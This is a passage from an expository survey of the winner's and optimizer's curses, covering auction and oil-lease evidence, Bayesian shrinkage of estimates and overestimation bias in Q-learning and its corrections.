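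Researchers are still debating how to describe such mistakes. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares a new theory with Avery and Kagel's 1997 second-price auction experiment. Two bidders each saw one of two numbers drawn between 1 and 4, and the item was worth the sum of the two. A naive bidder, who ignores what winning implies, bids x + 2.5, where x is the number they saw and 2.5 is the average of the other number. In the symmetric equilibrium each bidder bids 2x, because in a tie both numbers are the same. Experienced bidders bid 1.34x + 1.99 on average, which is between the two rules but closer to the naive one. Naive bidding was more common among inexperienced bidders.

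Language models make similar errors. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had each of five models bid against copies of itself in groups of three. In the common-value auctions, all five deviated more from the theoretical bid in the first-price format than in the second-price one, as people do. GPT-4o's average deviation was 60% of the average theoretical bid in first-price auctions and 41% in second-price ones. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost perfectly in sealed-bid auctions where it knew its own value, but its deviations in the common-value auctions were still 30% and 15%.

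These results may partly reflect a different mistake. The true value always lay between 20 and 29, but the estimates could be off by as much as 20. An estimate between 9 and 40, which a bidder received 77.5% of the time, therefore gave no information about where between 20 and 29 the value lay. A model that relied on such an estimate would have bid badly even without rivals. The newest of the five models also dates from August 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

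### Returns on real leases

Evidence from actual oil leases is harder to interpret. Mead, Sorensen and colleagues (1980), in *Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sales*, followed 1,223 leases that the US government sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. Companies abandoned 62% of the leases without producing anything, produced oil or gas at a loss on 15%, and made a profit on 23%. The average return was 11.43% a year before tax, compared with 19.81% for US manufacturing.

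They also studied 271 leases that the state of Louisiana issued in the same region between 1945 and 1948. These attracted an average of 1.4 bids each and returned 18.98% a year. The first federal leases in Louisiana attracted an average of 3.68 bids each and returned 7.84%. Without the cost of the winning bids, the state leases would have returned 19.50% and the full set of federal leases 19.10%. This suggests that the federal leases did worse because companies paid more for them, not because they held less oil.

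But a low return doesn't prove that bidders failed to allow for the winner's curse. Mead and colleagues suggest that companies may have accepted low returns on unexplored tracts for the chance of a huge discovery, or for an advantage in later sales nearby. In their 1986 paper, Mead, Moesidjord and Sorensen cite later work on after-tax returns and describe the leases' returns as competitive overall.

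In 1987 Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analysed the same sales with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, and found that the companies would have made a profit even if real oil prices had stayed constant. They also calculated how much each of 18 firms or consortia would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a single number while the others' bids stayed the same. Thaler reports that the most profitable multiplier was below one for 12 of the 18, with a median of 0.68, and was 0.15 for Texaco. But these multipliers were chosen in hindsight, so they partly reflect which tracts happened to contain oil.

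Average profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. This could be the winner's curse, but Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred another explanation. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a company could have allowed correctly for the number of rivals it expected and still have bid too much on an unusually popular tract.

The 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues provides some evidence that companies did allow for the curse. Until late 1975 the largest oil companies could legally pool their information and bid jointly, yet joint bids made up only 18.6% of all bids by the twelve largest bidders. In the researchers' model, fear of the winner's curse already keeps rival bids low on a poor tract with few competitors, so a company with a high estimate may do better bidding alone than sharing the tract with partners. As the model predicts, joint bidding was rare on tracts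 with fewer than five potential bidders.

### What differs from one person's choice

When a company chooses among its own projects, their true values can differ, and the company may choose the wrong one. In a pure common-value auction, all the estimates are of the same lease, which is worth the same to every bidder. Regret is therefore zero, and the optimizer's curse equals the maximization bias.

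The estimates are also spread among competitors. A company that had all of them could average them to get an unbiased estimate of the lease's value. A bidder normally sees only its own estimate and has to correct it before knowing whether it is the highest.

The benefit of bidding less depends on what rivals do. In the worked example with four bidders, suppose the other three bid their full estimates. The fourth bidder's best discount is still e, but it wins only one auction in 64 and its average profit per auction is e/320. If all four used that discount, it would win one auction in four and average e/10. Atlantic Richfield therefore stood to gain from explaining the winner's curse to its rivals, whereas a company choosing among its own projects can correct its estimates without anyone else's cooperation.

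## Decision analysis and the naming of the optimizer's curse, 1974 to 2006

In 1974 K. C. Brown published a two-page note in the *Journal of Finance* about an "apparent bias" in revenue estimates for capital projects, such as new factories. He observed that forecasts for adopted projects will look too optimistic because companies don't adopt the projects with low forecasts. This selection occurs even when a company is choosing among its own projects and has no rival bidders.

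Adopted projects are overestimated even if a company doesn't rank projects and simply adopts all those with forecasts above a threshold. Suppose the true profits of proposed projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of €1 million, and the forecast errors are independent and have the same distribution. If the company adopts every project with a positive forecast, the adopted projects have an average forecast of €1.13 million and an average true profit of €0.56 million. Forecasts for the rejected projects are too low by the same amount on average, but nobody finds out what those projects would have earned.

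Managers had other explanations for overestimated revenues. When Pruitt and Gitman surveyed financial officers of Fortune 500 companies in 1987, 80% thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Of these, 37% blamed deliberate exaggeration and 36% blamed inexperience. Selection could have produced part of this impression, since officers see results only for projects that go ahead. But the survey collected opinions, so it can't show how much of the excess came from selection rather than exaggeration.

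Harrison and March wrote about the effect in 1984 in a journal on organisations, and gave decision analysts the term "postdecision surprise" for the outcome minus the estimate. An outcome depends partly on luck, so it can differ from the option's true value, which is the average outcome the option would produce. Smith and Winkler point out, in pages that Ben-Haim reprints, that the luck averages out over many decisions, so the average surprise approaches the average of true value minus estimate.

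Detecting the curse from a company's results can take many decisions. Suppose a company repeatedly picks the best-looking of three equally good options. Each estimate has a standard error of €1 million, and luck moves each outcome by a standard deviation of €5 million. The outcome falls short of the estimate by €0.85 million on average, but the shortfall has a standard deviation of about €5.1 million. The company would need about 140 such decisions before it could expect the average shortfall to be two standard errors above zero. Smith and Winkler accept in *The optimizer's curse* that the effect may be hard to demonstrate with real data.

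### The value an analysis claims to add

Smith and Winkler named the effect and proved it for any distribution of errors. *The optimizer's curse* opens with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment. The analysis looks fair, but she remembers that earlier recommendations turned out somewhat worse than promised, and she wonders whether her scepticism is justified. Smith and Winkler conclude that it is, and they call their remedy for analysts "disciplined skepticism".

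The curse also inflates analysts' estimates of the value their work adds. Smith and Winkler define the value added by an analysis as the estimate for the recommended option minus the estimate for a default option, which the client would have chosen without the analysis. The client chose the default before seeing any estimates, so its estimate is right on average. The optimizer's curse makes the recommended option's estimate too high, so the claimed value added is too high by the same amount.

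If the default is one of the options compared, the claimed value added can never be negative, because the recommended option has the highest estimate, but the real value added can be. Suppose there are two options, the default is truly better by one standard error, and the errors are independent and normal. The claimed value added will average 0.20 standard errors, but following the recommendation will lose 0.24 on average, because the client sometimes gives up the better option. This matters to anyone who uses such estimates to judge whether analysis is worthwhile. *The optimizer's curse* cites Clemen and Kwit's 2001 study of the value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak in the 1990s.

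### Correcting the estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's true value. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, describes how noisy the estimates are, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the two. The analyst then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, which is its expected true value given the estimates.

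The simplest case has a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate x with a normal error of standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the true value v is proportional to

e^(−(v−m)²/(2τ²)) · e^(−(x−v)²/(2σ²)).

The exponents add up to a quadratic in v, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (v−m)/τ² = (x−v)/σ², and therefore

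posterior mean = w·x + (1−w)·m, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The posterior mean is thus a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. The noisier the estimate, the more weight the prior mean gets.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives zero expected disappointment if the prior and the description of the errors are right. The full set of estimates determines every posterior mean, and so which option the analyst chooses. Each posterior mean is the option's expected true value given those estimates, so the expected disappointment from the chosen option is zero for every possible set of estimates. It is therefore also zero when averaged over all of them.

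The proof does not depend on the analyst picking the option with the highest posterior mean. An analyst who picked the lowest, or the third highest, would have no expected disappointment either. Picking the highest matters for the quality of the decision, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about the paper, adds a short proof of this. Given any set of estimates, each option's expected true value is its posterior mean, so no choice based on those estimates can have a higher expected true value than the option with the highest posterior mean.

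The Bayesian guarantee, unlike conditional unbiasedness, holds the estimates fixed and averages over the possible true values. Smith and Winkler argue that this is the right approach for a decision, because the decision-maker knows the estimates but not the true values. A reader quotes their argument in a comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

The guarantee holds across all projects, but the corrected estimates are too low on average for exceptionally good ones and too high for exceptionally bad ones. Suppose projects are worth 5 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and an analyst can estimate one of them only with a standard error of 5. If that project is truly worth 9, its posterior mean will average only about 5.6.

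*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also raises a puzzle. If the prior is extremely wide, w is almost 1, so the posterior means are almost the same as the raw estimates, yet the posterior means are free of the curse and the raw estimates are not. This is possible because the proof draws the true values from the same wide prior, so the options usually lie far apart and the errors seldom affect the choice. With two options, errors of standard deviation 1 and a correct prior of standard deviation τ, the raw winning estimate is too high by 0.56/√(1+τ²) on average, which is only 0.06 if τ is 10. But if the options are equally good, an analyst who assumes that wide prior will still overestimate the winner by almost 0.56 on average.

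### When the ranking changes

The correction can change the order of the options when their estimates differ in precision. Take a prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and two options:

| | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on the estimate, w | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | 4/29 = 0.14 | 5.7 |
| Option B | 8 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 7.4 |

B is the better choice, even though A has the higher estimate. Under these assumptions, there is about an 80% chance that B is truly better. A would become the better choice only if its estimate exceeded 22.4.

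A commenter on Muehlhauser's post constructed a similar case with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels include a random error equal to the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice. The highest of these nine labels is 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks that box, gets 15 coins fewer than expected, and ends up with 5 fewer than the box with the exact label contains.

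### When the prior mean is uncertain

An analyst may know roughly how much similar options differ from one another without knowing how good the group is overall. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version handles this by placing a prior on the group's mean. It shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of the original prior mean and the average of all the estimates.

Suppose the group mean has a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation s, and the true values vary around the group mean with standard deviation τ. With n options and independent errors of standard deviation σ, the average estimate differs from the group mean with a variance of (τ² + σ²)/n. The estimated group mean is therefore a weighted average of m and the average estimate, with a weight of

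s² / (s² + (τ² + σ²)/n)

on the average estimate. The analyst then uses this figure in place of m in the earlier formula.

For example, let m be 5, let all three standard deviations be 2, and let four options have estimates of 8, 9, 11 and 12. The average estimate is 10 and gets a weight of 2/3, so the estimated group mean is 8.3. The best-looking option then has a posterior mean of 10.2. An analyst who fixed the group mean at 5 would get 8.5 for that option, even though all four estimates suggest a higher group mean.

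A whole group of options can have high estimates because they all rest on the same mistaken figure, as in the oil-field plans described earlier. The formula above assumes independent errors, so it would treat the shared mistake as evidence that the group is good. An analyst who suspects such a mistake has to include it in the error model.

Positive correlation between the errors reduces the curse, but Smith and Winkler note that positive correlation between the true values makes it worse, because the options are then closer together and harder to tell apart. With two options, a prior standard deviation of 2 and errors of standard deviation 1, the raw winning estimate is too high by 0.25 on average if the true values are independent, and by 0.40 if their correlation is 0.75.

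### Decision trees with many small choices

The statisticians Rogard, Gelman and Lu were working on the same problem independently. In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (2007), they studied decisions that a person has to make separately in many situations. They submitted the paper in October 2003, and it appeared online in March 2006, the same month as Smith and Winkler's.

Their example is a choice between two ways of teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts. A planner wants to know which method to use in each district, and what the national average test score would be if every district used its better method. The second question has the same structure as the decision tree described earlier, so the planner will overestimate the national average by using the higher observed average in each district.

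This figure assumes that every district uses the method that is truly better there, so the error they study is maximization bias, not the optimizer's curse. A planner who has to choose from noisy data will achieve less. Suppose the two methods' true effects in each district are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. If the planner picks the method with the higher estimate in each district, that estimate averages 0.80, the truly better method's effect averages 0.56, and the chosen method's true effect averages 0.40. A planner who corrects only for maximization bias would predict an average effect of 0.56, which is still 0.16 too high.

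Rogard and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, a parametric bootstrap, uses the fitted model to estimate the bias. Since the true gap between the two methods is unknown, they put the observed gap and the estimated noise into the bias formula and subtracted the result.

This works only partly, because noise also affects the observed gap. If the two methods are equally good, noise makes them look different, so the correction is usually too small. With a known standard error of 1, one round of the bootstrap reduces the bias from 0.56 to 0.33 when the true means are equal. If the true means are 2 apart, it turns an overestimate of 0.05 into an underestimate of 0.07. Rogard and colleagues mention that repeating the procedure can reduce the bias further but takes more computation.

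Their second correction is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that each method's effects in individual districts vary around a national mean. The model uses the data from all the districts to estimate the national means, the variation between districts and the noise. It then adjusts each district's result towards the national mean for that method, by more when the noise is large compared with the variation between districts.

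They tested the corrections on simulated data with 20 districts and three observations of each method per district. Both corrections reduced the bias, and the Bayesian one did at least as well as the bootstrap. They concluded that shrinkage lowers both bias and variance in this problem, whereas for simple averages it lowers variance but increases bias. In one sentence of their results, they attribute an increase in variance to the Bayesian estimate. This contradicts their conclusion, so they probably meant the bootstrap. The bootstrap subtracts most when the two observed averages are close, which lowers the lowest winning estimates further and spreads the results out.

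The Bayesian model did not always lead to better choices than the raw averages. Its choices were sometimes slightly worse when the national means were only 0.01 apart, and as good or better when they were 0.2 apart. Shrinking two equally noisy estimates towards the same point can't change which is higher, so the model can improve a district's choice only if one method is better nationally. If that difference is tiny, the model's estimate of it is mostly noise.

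Gelman returned to the paper in July 2026, in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. He wrote that other researchers had cited it only three times in twenty years, and suggested that its "dry-as-dust title" might be one reason. He considered Smith and Winkler's paper better, mainly because they had made a stronger case that the problem matters. He also thought each paper had a lot of material that the other lacked. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while he and his colleagues studied many choices between two options.

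### Where the prior comes from

The guarantee of zero expected disappointment depends on the prior, and critics object that nobody knows what prior to use. Ben-Haim, an engineer, summarises Smith and Winkler's remedy in his lecture notes and then asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function, here the prior and the distribution of the errors.)

He proposes an alternative that doesn't need a prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be furthest off without the true value falling below it. In the simplest version, an option's robustness is

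(estimate − minimum acceptable value) / error scale.

For options A and B in the table above, with a minimum of 6, A's robustness is (10 − 6)/5 = 0.8 and B's is (8 − 6)/1 = 2, so B is the safer choice. The two are equally robust at a minimum of 7.5, and A is more robust above that.

Ben-Haim also shows that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is the one most likely to reach the minimum. In his examples, which include normal and uniform distributions, the decision-maker needs to know only the relative sizes of the errors. But these examples centre each option's true value on its estimate, which means taking the estimate at face value. With a minimum of 7.8, A is more robust than B, but under the prior in the table, A has a 13% chance of reaching that minimum and B has a 33% chance. Choosing the most robust option makes some allowance for noise, but it doesn't provide an estimate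 of that option's likely value.

A similar debate arose among people who compare charities by how much good they do per dollar. Muehlhauser's post was partly about Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Karnofsky was sceptical of explicit calculations that gave some interventions, such as reducing existential risks from artificial intelligence, an astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser replied that some scepticism is justified and recommended Smith and Winkler's method. Several readers were unsatisfied. One said it wasn't obvious which prior to use, and another worried that the adjusted figures still rested on prior guesses and might hide old mistakes. Chris Smith discussed the Bayesian proposal again in his 2019 essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, on the website Coverage Critic, and the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page lists further posts up to March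 2026.

The choice of prior matters most for very large claims. Suppose a charity programme has an estimated value of 1,000 with a standard error of 300. Under a normal prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the posterior mean is 5.04, so the estimate has almost no effect. If instead one programme in a thousand is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 5, the posterior mean is about 200. A typical programme is worth about 5 under both priors, but exceptional programmes are much rarer under the normal one, and an evaluator may have little evidence about how rare they are.

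One reply is that an analyst can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a prior. When errors are normally distributed, taking an estimate at face value gives the same answer as using a prior that treats every possible value as equally likely, which hardly anyone believes about charities or investments. A rough prior may therefore still be an improvement. Suppose there are three options, the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst knows the prior mean but not the prior standard deviation.

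| Assumed prior standard deviation | Weight on the estimate | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (estimates at face value) | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.36 |

An analyst who assumes too wide a prior removes only part of the curse, and one who assumes too narrow a prior underestimates the winner on average. In this example every prior in the table is better than none, but that isn't always so. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 1/3, the raw winning estimate would be 0.09 too high, while an analyst who assumed a prior standard deviation of 0.1 would underestimate the winner by 0.73.

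Another reply is that the estimates themselves contain information about the prior. A reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that statisticians already use this information in hierarchical models. In the box example, the nine noisy labels have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. The labels therefore give little reason to think the boxes differ much, although nine labels are too few to be sure.

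Noah Haber, writing about GiveWell's models, recommends a rule that doesn't require a prior for the true values. Under this rule, evaluators describe the uncertainty in each estimate and base decisions on a low percentile of the resulting distribution, such as the 20th. For a normal distribution centred on the estimate, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard errors below the estimate. Options A and B then score 5.8 and 7.2, close to their posterior means of 5.7 and 7.4.

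That agreement is partly a coincidence. Haber's rule lowers every noisy estimate, while adjusting toward a prior mean raises the estimates below it. The rule also subtracts the same amount regardless of the number of options. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, this removes the overestimate almost exactly. With two options, the winner's adjusted score is on average 0.28 standard errors too low, and with ten it is 0.70 standard errors too high.

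## Overestimation in learned action values, from 1993

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in the long run. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

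The agent has to estimate these values. In Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When action a earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′.

A correct target would use the largest true value in s′, but Q-learning uses the largest estimate, which is the maximum estimator. If the estimates in s′ are noisy but right on average, the target is too high on average by γ times the maximization bias.

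Later updates spread this excess to earlier states. Q(s, a) is one of the estimates the agent compares when it updates the states that lead to s, so the estimates for those states include some of the excess, and taking the maximum adds more. If the maximum adds an average excess of c at every step and the discount factor is γ, an estimate many steps from the end is too high by γc + γ²c + γ³c + ..., which approaches γc/(1−γ). When γ is 0.95, that is 19 times c.

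Overestimation does harm when it is larger for some actions or states than for others. If it were the same everywhere, the agent would make the same choices as it would without it.

### When distant states look better than the goal

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated when this would stop an agent from learning. They studied agents that estimate values in rarely visited states with a neural network or a similar method, which makes errors even when the rewards aren't random. They assumed that the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. If all n actions in the next state are equally good, the earlier formula for uniform errors gives an average excess of c = ε(n−1)/(n+1), and the target is too high by γc.

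Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. The last action is worth 1, and true values shrink by a factor of γ with each step back, so the agent can find the goal by moving towards higher values. With an excess of c at every step, each value is instead γ times the sum of the next value and c. Going back from the goal, the values approach γc/(1−γ). If that level is above 1, distant states look better than the goal, and the agent has no reason to approach it. This happens when

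γ > 1/(1+c).

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is 0.067 and the limit on the discount factor is 0.9375. At a discount factor of 0.9, the values fall with distance from the goal, as they should, from 1 towards 0.6. At 0.95, they rise with distance towards 1.27.

A lower discount factor creates a different problem on long paths: it makes the true values of neighbouring states far from the goal almost equal. A small overestimate in one update can then reverse the order of two neighbours, even if the agent has learned every other value on the path correctly. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz found that errors above 0.0094 would cause failure at any discount factor.

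These are worst cases. The excess reaches c only when all the actions are equally good, in which case no choice can be wrong. But real problems can come close. In a maze, a step in the wrong direction often lowers the value by only a few per cent, which is less than the error in this example.

Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. Their best method learned the task at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. In one of the less successful networks, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. Thrun and Schwartz concluded from these values that overestimation had prevented learning, but did not run a version without the overestimation.

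### Roulette

Q-learning converges to the true values if the agent stores each value separately in a table, keeps trying every action forever and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. Even then, the overestimation can last a very long time. In *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), an agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets at roulette or walk away with nothing. Nearly every bet lost 5.3 cents on average, and after each bet the agent faced the same choice again, so the best action was to walk away. With a discount factor of 0.95, and after 100,000 rounds of updating the value of every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67.

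The step size explains much of this. In round n the agent moved each estimate 1/n of the way to its target, so each estimate was the plain average of its targets so far. Suppose a bet on a single number wins $35 in the first round. In the second round, every bet's target includes 0.95 times $35, or $33.25. Even a bet that has lost twice now has an estimated value of $15.63.

This early excess fades slowly because new targets contain the old inflated estimates. Even if taking the maximum had added no more excess after round 100,000, halving the estimates would have taken more than 400,000 times as many rounds. Steps of 1/n^0.8, which give recent targets more weight, reduced the estimates to about $9.60.

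Van Hasselt's alternative, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them. To update A, the agent picks the action that looks best in the next state according to A, but takes that action's value from B. Since B has learned from different experiences, an action that looks good in A by luck is unlikely to look good by luck in B too. In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly.

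Double Q-learning was also tested in a maze of nine squares, where each move earned −12 or +10 with equal chance and the goal was worth 5. It learned to make better choices than Q-learning and collected much more reward over 10,000 steps, but its estimate of the value of the best action at the start was not much closer to the true value of 0.36.

### Why a split gives too low a value

In 2013 van Hasselt analysed the estimators behind the two algorithms. The maximum estimator is almost always too high on average. The double estimator is too low on average whenever it has any chance of picking an option that isn't among the best.

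Suppose two advertisements have true click rates of 5% and 4%, and a choice based on the first half of the data finds the better one 80% of the time. The second half gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen advertisement's rate, so the double estimator averages 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 4% = 4.8%. This equals the average true rate of the chosen advertisement, but is 0.2 points below the best rate. In general, the double estimator's average falls below the largest mean by the regret of choosing with half the data. This regret tends to be larger than it would be with all the data, because choices based on half the data are wrong more often.

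When all the options are equally good, the maximum estimator has its largest bias, but the double estimator has none, because no choice can be wrong. When one option is moderately better than the rest, the double estimator can have the larger bias. Van Hasselt conjectured a limit on the double estimator's underestimation and proved it for two options, where the underestimation is at most half the square root of the summed variances of the estimates used to choose between them.

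He also showed that the variance of the maximum of independent estimates is at most the sum of their variances. This holds because replacing one estimate with a new independent draw from the same distribution changes the maximum by no more than the difference between the two draws. The bound is very loose. For ten equally good options with independent normal errors of variance 1, it is 10, while the actual variance is 0.34.

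The same bound can fail for the average of the two estimates obtained by swapping the halves, although Van Hasselt states it for that average and later papers repeat it. Suppose one option is worth exactly 0, and the other's average in each half of the data is −1 or 3 with equal chance. The variances of the full-sample averages add up to 2. But the averaged double estimator is 3 with probability ¼, −½ with probability ½, and 0 with probability ¼, so its variance is 2.125. When the two options differ in value, switching between them adds variance that the bound omits.

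Unequal splits trade bias against variance, because choosing on more of the data gives fewer wrong choices but leaves less data for valuing the chosen option, which makes its value noisier. Van Hasselt simulated 300,000 visitors to a website whose advertisements had true click rates between 2% and 5%. With 30 advertisements, the maximum estimator was the most accurate, and choosing on a single visitor per advertisement was by far the least accurate. With 3,000 advertisements, and so only 100 visitors for each, the maximum estimator was the least accurate, and choosing on a single visitor was almost the most accurate, even though its typical error was about 1.3 percentage points in both cases.

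### Two compromises

D’Eramo, Nuara and Restelli (2016), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value through Gaussian Approximation*, proposed a weighted average of all the estimates:

weighted estimate = w(1)·x(1) + w(2)·x(2) + … + w(n)·x(n).

The weight w(i) is the probability that option i would come out highest if one drew new estimates from normal distributions centred on the observed ones. A clear winner gets almost all the weight, while options with nearly equal top estimates share it. The weighted average's bias always lies between those of the double and maximum estimators. It cannot exceed the maximum estimator's because an average of the estimates cannot exceed the highest one. It cannot fall below the double estimator's because an option tends to get more weight when its estimate is too high.

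Waltz and Okhrin use a statistical test instead of probabilities. They compare each option with the leader, c, and keep it if

(x(i) − x(c)) / √(SE(i)² + SE(c)²) ≥ z,

where SE is an estimate's standard error and z is a negative cutoff set by the significance level, −1.28 for a 10% level. The testing estimator is the plain average of the options that remain. At a significance level of 50% only the leader remains, so the result is the maximum estimator. A lower level keeps more options and lowers the estimate when all the estimates are equally noisy. For two such options, this is the same rule as the hybrid that Blumenthal and Cohen studied in 1968.

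For instance, if two options have estimates of 3 and 2, each with a standard error of 1, the maximum estimator returns 3. The weighted estimator gives the higher estimate a weight of 0.76 and returns 2.76. The difference is not significant at the 10% level, so the testing estimator averages the two and returns 2.5.

The table compares the estimators for two options with independent normal errors and standard errors of 1. Each cell gives the bias in estimating the largest mean, with the mean squared error in brackets. The double estimator here averages the results from before and after swapping the roles of the two halves.

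| Gap between true means | Maximum | Double | Weighted | Testing, 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.32) | 0.40 (0.85) | 0.25 (0.82) |
| 1 | 0.20 (0.80) | −0.31 (1.58) | 0.04 (0.80) | −0.09 (0.92) |
| 2 | 0.05 (0.90) | −0.32 (1.82) | −0.08 (0.98) | −0.16 (1.19) |
| 3 | 0.01 (0.97) | −0.20 (1.69) | −0.07 (1.08) | −0.10 (1.23) |

The testing estimator has the smallest error at a tie, the weighted and maximum estimators are about equally accurate at a gap of 1, and the maximum estimator is the most accurate at larger gaps. The double estimator has the largest error in every row, even at a tie, where it is unbiased. Its advantage is that its bias is downward. An agent that repeatedly updates estimates from other estimates can't build up a growing overestimate if each step is too low on average.

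Swapping the halves gives a second estimate, which can be averaged with the first. D'Eramo, Cini and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Approximation for Bias Reduction in Q-Learning*, write that a single split has double the variance of this average. Waltz and Okhrin point out that the two estimates are correlated, so averaging does not necessarily halve the variance. At a tie in this example, it lowers the variance from 2 to 1.32.

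The results change when there are more options. In simulations with 30 advertisements and rates between 2% and 5%, D'Eramo and colleagues (2016) found that the weighted estimator had the lowest mean squared error at every traffic level they tried. When all the advertisements had the same rate, the double estimator was best. The weighted estimator needs numerical integration or simulation to find its weights. The testing estimator is quick to compute, but the user has to choose its significance level.

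An agent's data are also less informative than independent samples. Waltz and Okhrin simulated observations that each resembled the previous one, and found that every estimator's bias and variance grew, but the estimators' order stayed the same. If successive observations have a correlation of 0.5, 100 of them estimate the mean about as precisely as 34 independent ones. The maximum estimator's bias at a tie then rises from 0.56 to 0.97 in the units of the table. Correlation between the options instead reduces the maximum estimator's bias, as with the oil-field plans earlier, but it makes the testing estimator too low unless the test allows for it.

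In early tests, more accurate estimators did not always produce better agents. In the noisiest versions of van Hasselt's maze, Double Q-learning found the best route sooner than an agent using the weighted estimator, even though its values were less accurate. In a simulation of currency trading, Double Q-learning earned less than plain Q-learning. D'Eramo and colleagues explained that one action was clearly better than the others in many of the trading states, and the maximum estimator does well in such cases.

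### How much of the excess in deep networks is statistical

A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network and takes its target values from an older copy of that network. Double DQN, the best-known correction for its overestimation, uses the current network to choose an action and the older copy to estimate that action's value. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, argue that overestimation persists because the two networks remain correlated, one being a delayed copy of the other. They trained two value functions on different batches of experience and used each to supply values for the other's targets. Their method reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and scored higher on 47 of 57 Atari games.

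This suggests that some of the overestimation left by Double DQN came from using related errors to choose and to value an action. The improvement doesn't measure that share exactly, because the new method also updated the network half as often and let the two value functions share most of their layers. Nagarajan and colleagues also measured overestimation against the return that the agent's own best-looking actions would earn. This measure corresponds to the optimizer's curse, so it includes regret as well as maximization bias.

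A more direct test is to add noise on purpose. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports that when the researchers added normal noise with mean zero to the target values, Q-learning's estimates settled above the optimal values. Taking the maximum over noisy values is therefore enough to cause overestimation, without any other fault in the algorithm. But the researchers chose the noise, so the experiment doesn't measure how much noise a trained network has. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the bias, which shows that the bias declines only slowly during learning. The paper names the network's approximation errors as a major source of uncertainty but leaves them out of its analysis, because treating them as independent noise would be too restrictive an assumption.

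Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a source of overestimation other than independent noise. A network tends to give the same action similar values in similar states, so when an action earns a positive reward, the update also raises that action's value in the next state. The maximum is then more likely to pick that action there, which raises the next target and the original value again. If the agent keeps replaying one such experience, with reward r and discount factor γ, the value approaches r/(1−γ), as though the reward came at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a single reward of 1 could be valued at 20.

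Their evidence comes from the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions. In batches of 32 experiences, they counted how often the best-looking next action matched the one just taken. If all actions were equally likely, this would happen about twice per batch, but it happened much more often. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that the values were wrong, since continuing in the same direction is often the right move in a maze game.

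The 2025 and 2026 results therefore support a statistical source of overestimation and at least one other, but they don't justify assigning a percentage to each. The sources also interact, because taking the maximum selects errors that the network's generalisation has created. Using a second value function removes only the errors that the two functions don't share. If both have learned from the same kind of reward to overvalue the same action, choosing the action with one and evaluating it with the other will still produce an inflated value.

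## Optimistic forecasts from optimizing a fitted model, from 1999

Many decisions involve more possible plans than a planner can score one by one. For example, a retailer decides how much of each product to stock, and a telecoms company decides how much capacity to add to each link of its network. The planner instead writes a formula for the value of any plan, estimates the unknown parts from data, and has a computer find the plan with the highest estimated value. That value is still the maximum of many noisy estimates, so it is too high on average.

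### Sample average approximation

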